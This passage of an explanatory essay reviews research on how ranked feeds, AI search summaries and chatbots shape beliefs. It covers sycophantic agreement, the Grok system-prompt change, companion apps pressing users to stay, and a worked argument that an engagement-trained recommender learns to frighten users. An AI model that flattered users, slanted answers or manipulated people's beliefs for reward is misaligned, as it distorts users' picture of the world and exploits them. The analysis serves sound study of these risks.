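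One of the experiment's measures included crime. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, and the researchers scored how closely each person's priorities matched those that Republicans tend to hold, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.425 for people who switched to the ranked feed and 0.378 for those who stayed on the chronological one. As in the Italian study of digital television, this measures which problems people think are important, not how common they think crime is. The combined score could also have risen because of inflation or immigration alone.

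The estimate of 0.12 may also be somewhat too high. Only 1,206 people were in the half of the experiment that turned the algorithm on, and in a group that size a small effect usually reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated it. Conservative posts made up only slightly more of the ranked feed (17.1%) than of the chronological one (14.6%), so a large shift in opinion would have been surprising.

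### Why switching off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the ranked feed can keep affecting what people see after they leave it, because it changes which accounts they follow. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, and a chronological feed shows whatever a person's followed accounts post. Suppose the nurse follows 50 accounts that together post 100 times a day, with one post about crime. The ranked feed shows her a local crime account that posts 20 times a day, and she follows it. When she later switches to the chronological feed, 21 of every 120 posts will be about crime, or 17.5%, up from 1%.

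The researchers found signs of this. After seven weeks, they examined participants' chronological feeds, whether or not people were using them. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. The size of this difference is uncertain, with an interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in the kinds of accounts they followed.

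Followed accounts probably aren't the whole explanation, because they can keep up the supply of conservative posts only for people who follow them. Only about one in ten participants followed any account that the researchers classed as conservative, and turning the algorithm on raised that share by 3.7 percentage points. The other participants may have kept opinions they already had. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky doesn't need daily reminders to go on distrusting him, and seven weeks is a short time to change one's mind back.

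The two groups also differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, had more education and used X more for news. The results held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match more closely on these and similar characteristics. But the ranked feed was X's default, so everyone on the chronological feed had changed a setting, and people who do that may react differently to the same posts.

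If the ranked feed does have lasting effects, this would help explain why the earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram found so little. Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off. Their participants spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different posts, but Milli and colleagues report that the effect on polarization, measured between two weeks and three months after the start, was not significant. This is evidence that removing the ranking for a few months doesn't reverse whatever influence it has had. It is weaker evidence that ranking has no influence on political attitudes, though many people read it that way.

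Another reason the chronological feed is an imperfect baseline is that writers learn which posts do well under the ranking system and produce more of them, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment that changes a few thousand feeds leaves everyone else's ranked, so it can't detect an influence that reaches everyone through what other people write. Gerbner's team had the same difficulty with light viewers of television.

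### How the results fit together

| Study | What changed | When people answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Nothing (users rated tweets from both feeds) | Right after each tweet | Ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | The day after a week of changes | 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer, 2.48 colder with more |
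| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed to ranked | After about seven weeks | More conservative views (0.12 SD), no change in feelings about the parties |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | After about seven weeks | No clear change |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | Two weeks to three months after the start | No significant change in polarization |

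The longest experiments in the table did not find the largest effects, although cultivation is supposed to build up over time. The studies differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence about duration. Whether the algorithm was switched on or off seems to matter more, since both studies that clearly failed to find an effect switched it off.

However, Piccardi's participants did respond to a reduction, perhaps because the extension removed nearly all of one kind of post, chosen for its likely effect on how people felt about the other party. Switching to a chronological feed makes many small changes, some of which may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, users saw less incivility but more politics. This could also explain why turning on X's algorithm didn't change feelings about the parties.

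Some attitudes also seem easier to change than others. People who have identified with a party for decades won't readily leave it because of a feed, but they may have no settled opinion about a new criminal investigation. Beliefs about crime could be easy or hard to change, and the nurse's may be firmer about her own street than about districts she never visits.

The Italian reform suggests that all of these experiments may have been too short to detect cultivation. Concern about crime hardly changed in the first few months after the reform, so an experiment lasting seven weeks, or even three months, would have missed the effect. The Italian case was a reduction in crime news, so taking a source away can also change what people worry about, given enough time.

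### Two studies of Bluesky users

Two studies that mention cultivation avoid this problem of scale by using records of millions of people. Both are by the same team and concern Bluesky, a social network that opened to the public in February 2024. Bluesky users can add feeds on particular subjects, and the records show when someone first liked, bookmarked, reposted or otherwise engaged with a feed.

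Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked in *Algorithmic Cultivation* whether people begin to write like the feeds they read. They studied a news feed, a science feed and Blacksky, which centers on Black users. For each feed, they compared people who engaged with it to people who never did. They matched the groups on 520 characteristics from at least the previous 30 days, including how often people posted, which phrases they used and how emotional their writing was. After matching, each comparison covered between 115,000 and 195,000 people.

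The researchers measured style by how often posts used pronouns, other function words and references to time, and compared each user's posts with the feed's average. People who had engaged with a feed were closer to its style than matched users, by 0.27 standard deviations for news, 0.33 for science and 0.43 for Blacksky. They were also closer in subject and meaning, by 0.40, 0.51 and 0.19 respectively. People who had engaged with the news feed or Blacksky used words expressing anger about a third more often than matched users, though the differences were small in standard deviations (0.14 and 0.13).

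These are large effects for this field, but nobody assigned the feeds at random. A woman who starts a biology degree may add the science feed and begin posting about cells in the same week. Matching her with someone who wrote similarly the month before can't separate the effect of the feed from the effect of the degree. People also counted as exposed if they posted to the feed themselves, so some of them helped create the style they appeared to pick up from it.

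Some of the apparent convergence may reflect people writing more, rather than a change in how they write. In the team's other study, people who engaged with the news feed later posted three times as often as matched users. An average over 100 posts varies less than one over 10, so it will usually be closer to any broad average, including a feed's. Longer text also repeats more words, and Pal and colleagues treat repetition as a sign that users are settling on a shared vocabulary.

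Even if people's writing really changed, their beliefs may not have. The nurse might pick up the phrase "crime wave" from her feed and still think crime is falling. The records also end in March 2024, soon after Bluesky opened, so they can't show whether the changes lasted.

The other study, Pal, Goyal and colleagues' *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (2026), looked at signs of distress and mentions cultivation only as background. The researchers matched about 165,000 people, roughly half of whom had engaged with the news feed, and followed their posts for two months. They estimated distress with software trained to recognize posts from Reddit forums on depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and loneliness.

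| Sign in users' posts | Engaged with the news feed | Matched users | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Anxiety | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Stress | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Loneliness | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.70 |

The figure for depression is implausibly large for an effect of adding a news feed. A difference of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, whereas the average in cultivation research is around 0.1. People who start discussing the news write about wars, layoffs and disease, and software trained on Reddit may misclassify some of those words as signs of depression. These people also write less about their own lives, which could lower the loneliness score. The researchers warn that their measures are not clinical assessments.

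The timing doesn't look like cultivation either. Signs of depression, anxiety and stress rose sharply right after the first engagement, then fell somewhat and leveled off. Cultivation is a gradual change in outlook, so its effects would start small and grow. A sudden jump fits better with people having just joined a conversation, and they did comment far more than the matched users afterwards (2.04 comments a day compared with 0.28).

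The researchers also found that each bookmarked feed was associated with a much larger increase in distress than each comment. But bookmarking a feed can bring a person hundreds of posts, while a comment is a single act, so the comparison doesn't show that reading does more harm than talking. The study also provides no evidence about ranking for engagement, because Bluesky's news feed puts the newest items first, so any distress it caused came from the news itself.

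### One mainstream or many small ones

Some writers argue that now that feeds are personalized, many small mainstreams have replaced the single large one. *Cultivation Theory in the Digital Age* (2025), a review of the theory since 2005, calls this "niche-streaming". According to this argument, members of an online community become more like each other and less like everyone else. The review offers no new data to support this.

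The claim can be tested by comparing differences within groups with differences between them. Suppose that two members of one community think 2% and 6% of events in their city are violent, while two members of another think 10% and 14%. If both communities were drawn toward a single mainstream, all four estimates might end up near 8%. If each community had its own small mainstream, the first pair might both end up at 3% and the second pair at 13%. People within each community would then agree more than before, but the communities would be further apart.

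None of these studies measured beliefs in this way, but several have relevant results. Pal and colleagues found both patterns in people's writing. People who engaged with any of the three feeds used less internet slang, said "I" less often and said "they" more often, which looks like one mainstream. But the topics they wrote about sometimes shifted differently depending on the feed. Talk of fact-checking became more common among users of the news feed and less common among users of the other two. The researchers concluded that there was "not one mainstream but several".

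The evidence on topics is weaker than the evidence on style. The researchers report 12 of 293 topics, chosen because they changed significantly for at least two of the feeds. Chance would produce about two such topics, so some of the changes are probably real. But several of the reported changes are falls of more than 1,000%, and a share of someone's posts can't fall by more than 100%. These percentages presumably compare one small change with another, and they don't show how much people's interests shifted.

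X's algorithm also had some effects that all users shared and others that differed by group. According to Gauthier and colleagues, it raised the conservative share of political posts both for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) and for Republicans and independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%), but it favored activists from the user's own side, so it promoted different activists to each group. In the tweets that Milli and colleagues collected, the ranked feed was more partisan and more hostile toward the other side for left-leaning and right-leaning users alike. So a left-leaning user and a right-leaning user might see no posts in common and still both learn that the other side is contemptible.

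People who see content with the same slant don't necessarily converge in their beliefs. On X, the shift toward conservative views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, although the sample was too small to be sure. That would widen the gap between the groups. In Gerbner's terms, this is closer to resonance than to mainstreaming, if agreeing with a message counts as a match the way living on a dangerous street does.

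Giving people more control over their feeds might produce more small, separate groups that each share an outlook. In Milli's simulation, the feed built from users' stated preferences had fewer tweets from political opponents than the feed ranked for engagement. The engagement feed showed people opponents' tweets they would have preferred to avoid, though these were often the angriest ones.

### Testing beliefs about risk

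None of the four experiments measured how common people think crime is, or how likely they think they are to become victims. The evidence that ranking can change political attitudes makes it more plausible that ranking can also change estimates of risk, but people may form the two differently. A post can make someone dislike a politician without giving them any information, whereas an estimate of crime is at least partly a judgment about facts.

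Researchers now have the tools for a direct test. Piccardi's extension reranks a feed without the platform's cooperation, and a language model could identify reports of violent crime as easily as it identifies hostile posts. Researchers could randomly assign people selection weights of 2 or 20, show them only true reports, and measure their estimates of violent crime and their fear every month.

Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Evidence from Italy suggests it would also have to run for a year or more. Keeping participants that long could be difficult, since about a fifth of Gauthier's dropped out within seven weeks. The extension works only in a computer's browser, so participants who also used X on their phones would still see the ordinary ranking there, which would dilute the effect.

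The researchers should also keep asking questions after the feeds return to normal, and record which accounts people have followed in the meantime. If estimates of crime stayed high only among people who had followed crime accounts, the likely reason would be that they were still seeing crime reports. If estimates stayed high among everyone, the belief would not depend on continued exposure to those reports.

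## Chatbots and AI summaries as the source of a person's picture of the world

Like a feed, an AI system that answers a question leaves out most of what it could have mentioned, but it also rewords what it keeps. The person asking sees few of the sources and none of the omissions, which should strengthen cultivation. The system can also tailor the answer to that person, who can ask follow-up questions, and these two features could either strengthen or weaken cultivation.

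### Few people look behind the answer

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. This difference may partly reflect what people were searching for, since someone who wants to know the boiling point of alcohol doesn't need to read further. But it remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query.

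The 1% is far below the third of people in the Reuters Institute's six-country survey who said they always or often click through. The two studies cover different populations, but people probably also overestimate how often they check. Links may reassure people who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which citations made people trust AI answers more, even when the citations were wrong or invented.

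Cultivation also requires a source to keep showing roughly the same picture. *The Rise of AI Search* examined 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information.

AI answers may also give people more information in common, which mainstreaming requires. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in the fall of 2024. Some readers saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles from the Post's archive. With AI answers, 55% of readers got information on the most widely read topics, compared with 37% without. The average reader also got information on a wider range of topics.

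However, the researchers counted an answer as consumed once it appeared on the screen, whether or not anyone read it. When they counted only the articles that people opened, the 55% fell to 35%, slightly below the figure for ordinary search. They also compared topics rather than claims, so two readers who got answers about crime would count as having something in common even if one was told that crime was rising and the other that it was falling.

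### Accurate history with a slant

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues tested whether wording and emphasis can change opinions when the facts are right. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to four groups, all of which read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's summaries, and the other three read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

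| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries matter most here, because nobody had asked the model for a slant. Their effect is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. Daniel Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had half expected to find nothing. The team had deliberately chosen events that few people know much about, and he thought summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have shown no effect.

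The result is also a little fragile, because the default summaries had no detectable effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when the researchers analyzed each group separately. Small effects are easier to miss in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that there was no effect. The experiment also can't show which source is slanted, only that the two differ, because Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline.

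Karell suggested that small effects might add up over many uses of a chatbot, as cultivation theory would predict. But his team measured opinions only once, right after people read the summaries. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to testing the effect of repeated use. In its experiments, people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves.

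### One-sided summaries of health risks

An experiment on health comes closer to beliefs about danger. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary. The researchers had told the model to base it on only the benefits or only the harms.

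The summaries contained only information already on the page, yet they shifted attitudes toward the side they presented, by 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms. Summaries of harms also made people less inclined to use the product and changed their views on regulating it, each by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The effects of benefit summaries on these two outcomes were too small to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

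These people could have read a few lines further down the list to see what the summary left out. Chatbot users have no such list, so the effect could well be larger for them. People also rated the summaries of harms as more useful than the summaries of benefits, so a company that judges answers by users' ratings might be tempted to emphasize danger.

Xu and colleagues asked whether each product was good or bad, harmful or beneficial, and foolish or wise. The answers are closer to second-order beliefs than to estimates of how many people raw milk makes ill. They also made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often real summaries are one-sided.

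### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can also make beliefs more accurate. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In one experiment with 903 people, some then talked with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue against the theory. Their average confidence fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had leaned toward believing the theory leaned against it afterward. Among people who talked with the model about an unrelated topic, average confidence fell by only 1.4 points.

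The team's other experiment, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. When the model had to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. Shortening the replies made no clear difference, nor did presenting the conversation as a debate or warning people that the AI would try to change their minds. But the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, so each of these changes might still have weakened the effect somewhat.

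A single message tailored to the person's reasons achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. So a well-chosen paragraph of facts can have most of the effect of a conversation, and an AI summary above search results could supply such a paragraph.

An assistant can also give the nurse information that her feed never includes. Her feed shows her robberies, but she can ask the assistant how many people ride the number 14 bus for every one who gets robbed on it. If the assistant has good figures, its answer could largely correct an estimate that a year of scrolling had distorted. This is the best reason to expect chatbots to weaken cultivation.

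A person who asks a chatbot still has to think of the question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research by Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky which found that people tend to word searches to match what they already believe. A person who is worried about coffee, for example, searches for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", doesn't see the search as biased, and gets results that fit the worry. Washington Post readers who had AI answers were 11 percentage points more likely to search again without opening an article. The second search would have helped only if it was broader than the first, or at least different.

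The facts used to correct conspiracy theories could probably also mislead if someone selected them to support one side. Costello and colleagues had instructed their model to disagree with users, and an assistant without that instruction may agree instead.

### Agreement with the user's own false beliefs

AI models often agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several forms that studies have measured, including agreeing with factual errors, endorsing what a user did in a quarrel, and failing to question how the user describes a situation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic.

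Batista and Griffiths treat this agreement as a form of selection. In their model, a user tells a chatbot what they suspect, and the chatbot replies with examples one would expect to see if the suspicion were true. The user mistakes these for a fair sample.

Suppose a man thinks his neighbors are equally likely to mean him harm or to be ordinary people. He expects 60% of their dealings with him to be unfriendly if they mean harm, and 20% if they are ordinary. By Bayes' rule, each unfriendly example should triple the odds that they mean harm (60 divided by 20), and each friendly one should halve them (40 divided by 80). Ten typical examples from ordinary neighbors would include two unfriendly ones, and the odds would end at about 28 to 1 against harm. If a chatbot made up ten examples to fit his suspicion, six would be unfriendly, and the odds would end at about 46 to 1 in favor of harm. He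 would have reasoned correctly from both sets, but the made-up examples are not evidence about his neighbors.

Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "each number is two more than the last". After each guess, a chatbot gave another set that fit the rule. When the sets came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale as their guesses failed. When an ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose the sets, only 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points.

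The chatbot made people more confident in wrong answers without giving them any false examples. But few people have strong feelings about even numbers. People may hold on more firmly to a political belief or a grudge, or they may know more about the subject and notice when the examples are one-sided.

### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe another process, in which a person lets the system settle what they think. They set three conditions: the person adopts a belief because of the system's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other situations. They distinguish this from delegation, where someone asks an assistant to collect the arguments and then decides for themselves. The paper contains definitions and examples but no data on how often belief offloading happens.

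The nurse would be offloading a belief if she asked whether the schools across the river were any good, treated "not really" as settled, and turned down an apartment there a year later because of it. One answer could start this, whereas cultivation needs a repeated pattern. She also knows that she asked, while a heavy television viewer may never notice having formed a view.

Offloading can be reasonable, because the system may draw on more knowledge than the person has. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should usually defer to AI systems that have proved reliable, but should weigh the output alongside their other reasons rather than let it replace them. He would withhold that trust when a question falls outside the area where the system has proved reliable, or when the person knows something that the output probably doesn't take into account. He warns that people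 may find this hard to judge because AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt as a human expert might.

### A man who fears his neighbors

Suppose the man suspects that the family next door wants to drive him out, and he asks his assistant about them every evening. All three processes could make him more afraid.

Cultivation would occur if the assistant kept including reports of neighbor disputes and harassment in its answers, and he gradually came to think of neighbors in general as dangerous. This could happen even if the assistant never commented on the family next door. Belief offloading could begin on the first evening, if he asked whether the family wanted him gone, read that they probably did, and stopped greeting them. If the assistant had told him that they probably didn't, he might have dropped the idea, so offloading could also have left him with a true belief. With agreement,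 he supplies the belief himself, as when he writes that they slammed the gate to intimidate him and the assistant replies that anyone would feel threatened.

Reading one conversation might not show which process was at work. A better test would compare him with a trusting neighbor who used the same assistant just as often:

| Process | What happens to the fearful man and the trusting neighbor | What happens if the company changes the answers |
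|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Their beliefs drift toward the same picture over months | Both drift slowly toward the new picture |
| Belief offloading | Both adopt whatever the assistant concludes, perhaps after one answer | Both adopt the new conclusion when they next ask |
| Agreement | Each becomes surer of what they already believed, so they move apart | Nothing, as long as the new answers still agree with them |

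In his case, the AI is probably mostly agreeing with him. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that the assistants most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by validating what the user already believed. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people think or feel, and the distortion tended to grow as a conversation went on. Batista and Griffiths also cite experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which an agreeable AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced they were in the right.

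In SciTechDaily's *Is AI Really Just a Tool?* (2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that a chatbot's agreement can make a false belief feel shared with another person, and therefore more real. Writing the belief in a notebook would not have this effect. Her argument is philosophical, though it draws on cases of people with delusions who had involved a chatbot in their thinking.

Making the assistant less agreeable would not entirely solve the problem, because it knows the family only through him. Suppose he notices 60 things they do in a month, and six of them are unfriendly. He tells the assistant about all six but mentions only four of the other 54, because most are too ordinary to report, such as the neighbors taking in their trash cans. His reports then have a selection weight of 13.5, and 60% of what the assistant reads about the family is unfriendly, when the true share is 10%.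 Even an assistant that weighed this evidence impartially would conclude that he had a problem with his neighbors, unless it asked him about the other days.

The processes can also combine. After the assistant has agreed with him for months, he might start to accept whatever it suggests about the family, including accusations that had never occurred to him.

### When an operator changes the instructions

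An operator can also decide what picture of the world an assistant gives. In May 2025, replies from xAI's model Grok to users of X began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely rejected claim that white farmers there are victims of an organized campaign of killing. The users' questions were unrelated, and the Associated Press reported that some were about baseball and video games. xAI said on X that somebody had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every question. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated company policies. xAI promised to publish the prompt and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

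If somebody changed Grok to influence what people believe, the attempt was clumsy. Users noticed almost immediately because Grok brought up South African farmers when they asked about baseball, and xAI reversed the change too soon for it to have any gradual effect. But such an attempt takes little work. A few lines of text changed Grok's answers for users all over the site at once, whereas changing the picture of the world on American television in 1975 would have required persuading three networks and a great many scriptwriters.

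A more careful operator would change only the answers to relevant questions and keep the facts accurate. The PNAS Nexus experiment nearly tested this with its framed summaries. Readers of all political leanings gave more liberal opinions after reading the liberal summaries, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Someone reading one of these summaries at home would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

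Publishing the system prompt would expose a slant that came from an instruction, if the published version was the one in use. It would not expose a slant from training, which Shu and colleagues think is the source of GPT-4o's default framing. In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Karell contrasts this with Wikipedia, where anyone can see an entry's edit history.

### Companion apps that don't want to say goodbye

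Companion apps offer a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, and some try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had another AI model chat briefly with companions on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and then say something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. Some replies hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, and others implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Some pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

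These tactics depend on guilt, curiosity or politeness, and they concern only the conversation itself. If the nurse stays ten minutes longer because her companion seems upset, she may feel differently about the companion, but her beliefs about the buses, the schools or the people across the river don't change. The app would also have to repeat the tactic the next evening, whereas a belief that the streets were dangerous could keep her at home with her phone without further prompting.

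A companion could do both, however. If it told her every night that her friends didn't really care about her, it would give her a picture of other people and a reason to stay, and she might gradually come to believe it.

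## The argument that an engagement-maximizing agent would shape beliefs

A companion app that turned its user against her friends might well get more of her evenings, even if its designers never planned this. Several researchers have argued that a system trained to hold people's attention could arrive at such a tactic without instructions. The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards the system for engagement over time, beyond the next click.
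2. Some beliefs about the outside world make people engage more later.
3. What the system shows people can produce those beliefs.
4. Training can find this connection and reinforce the behavior that makes use of it.

If all four are true, the system will tend to shape its users' beliefs, even though nobody asked it to. It would be using belief shaping as an instrumental strategy, changing what a user believes because the changed belief yields more reward later, not because the belief itself is rewarded. The cause would be harder to see than if the company rewarded the belief directly.

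### The user's beliefs as part of the state

In the formal version of the argument, the system's task is modeled as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state has to include everything about the past that still matters.

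A recommender's state usually records recent behavior, such as how many items of each kind a user clicked in the past hour and the past day. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use two imaginary students to show that this record is incomplete. Alice and Bob both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for what the user thinks and cares about. It affects how the user responds to the next item, and the items the user reads can change it.

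*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar model. At each step, a user picks an item from a list, and her internal state then changes in a way that depends on the list. The system observes only her choices. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained on long-term engagement has an incentive to move people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some preferences may be easier to satisfy because there is more material for them, or because people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones.

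Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, and all three play the same role in the mathematics. In practice, a person's preferences can change without their beliefs changing. The nurse could develop a taste for crime series while still thinking her city perfectly safe, so evidence that a system can change her tastes is not evidence that it can change her estimate of crime.

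### When frightening a user pays

Suppose a system shows the nurse one item a day, and she is either calm or worried about her city. She spends 10 minutes on an ordinary item in either state, but she spends 8 minutes on an alarming item when calm and 20 when worried. Each alarming item she sees while calm has a 0.3 chance of making her worried, and she then stays worried. These numbers are invented.

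A system that counts only today's minutes will show her ordinary items while she is calm, because 10 is more than 8. For a system that looks further ahead, write *d* for the discount factor per day. If it shows her ordinary items forever, their total value is:

ordinary = 10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10 / (1 − *d*)

A worried nurse who sees alarming items every day is worth twice as much:

worried = 20 / (1 − *d*)

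The system could also show her alarming items while she is still calm. It gets 8 minutes today. From tomorrow, there is a 0.3 chance that it has a worried user and a 0.7 chance that it is back where it started:

alarming = 8 + *d* × (0.3 × worried + 0.7 × alarming)

Collecting the "alarming" terms on one side gives:

alarming = (8 + 0.3*d* × worried) / (1 − 0.7*d*)

At a discount factor of 0.9, a worried user is worth 200, so alarming items are worth (8 + 54) / 0.37, or about 168, compared with 100 for ordinary items. The system will therefore frighten her, even though doing so slightly reduces engagement today.

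To find where the two plans are equally good, set "alarming" equal to "ordinary" and multiply both sides by (1 − *d*)(1 − 0.7*d*):

8(1 − *d*) + 6*d* = 10(1 − 0.7*d*)

8 − 2*d* = 10 − 7*d*

*d* = 0.4

If the daily discount factor is above 0.4, the agent does better by showing alarming items. A factor of 0.4 is a very short horizon, since a minute tomorrow counts for 0.4 of a minute today, and a minute the day after for only 0.16. The threshold is so low because an alarming item loses 2 minutes once, while a worried user spends 10 extra minutes every day.

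Worried users might also give up on the app. Suppose that after each day a worried user quits for good with probability *q*, while calm users never quit. At a discount factor of 0.9, a worried user is now worth:

worried = 20 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)) = 20 / (0.1 + 0.9*q*)

Showing a calm user an alarming item pays only if today's 8 minutes plus what follows are worth more than the 100 from ordinary items:

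8 + 0.9 × (0.3 × worried + 0.7 × 100) > 100

0.27 × worried > 29

worried > 107.4

This requires 0.1 + 0.9*q* to be below 0.186, so *q* must be below about 9.6% a day. If worried users quit faster than that, frightening them no longer increases engagement.

The same calculation for other discount factors gives a less obvious result:

| Discount factor per day | Value of ordinary items | Value of alarming items if nobody quits | Daily quitting rate above which fear stops paying |
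|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Fear never pays |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25 | 29.3 | 25.6% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 168 | 9.6% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,961 | 1.0% |

A system with a longer horizon gains more from frightening users who stay, but also loses more when they leave. With a discount factor of 0.6, it would go on frightening people even if a quarter of the worried ones left every day, while at 0.99 it would stop once about 1% a day were leaving. So the systems most likely to drive people away by frightening them have a medium horizon, long enough to benefit from the extra minutes but too short to give much weight to the lost users.

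The invented numbers favor the argument, since nobody has found that a single report makes three in ten calm people lastingly afraid. But the agent would still gain from frightening her if the effects were much smaller. With no quitting and a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of frightening her could fall from 30% to just over 2% per item, or, if the chance stayed at 30%, worry could add as little as 45 seconds a day instead of 10 minutes. The worry wouldn't have to last, because a single day of it would add 2.7 minutes on average (0.9 × 0.3 × 10), which is more than the 2 minutes lost by showing the report.

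### The incentive in a causal diagram

The example depends on its numbers, but one can also look for the incentive without having any. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, do this with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. A diagram has a node for the system's decision, a node for its reward, and other nodes for things in the world. For the nurse, there are two routes from one to the other:

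items shown → minutes today

items shown → her beliefs → minutes on later days

Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her beliefs if its choice of item would change the expected reward by affecting her beliefs alone, while everything else stayed as it would be under the best policy. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when it has a path from the decision to the reward that passes through that variable.

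The system has an incentive to change her beliefs only if it can change them and they affect her later engagement. The arrow into her beliefs represents the first premise, and the arrow out of them represents the second. Her upbringing may also affect how much crime news she reads, but the system has no incentive to change it because nothing it shows her now can alter how she grew up.

*Agent Incentives* uses a recommender rewarded for clicks as one of its two main examples, and finds that the recommender has an incentive to influence the user's opinions. The paper suggests this could happen even if worry doesn't make people read more, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. A system could then gain by showing her posts that stir up strong feelings and using the more predictable clicks to choose later posts more accurately.

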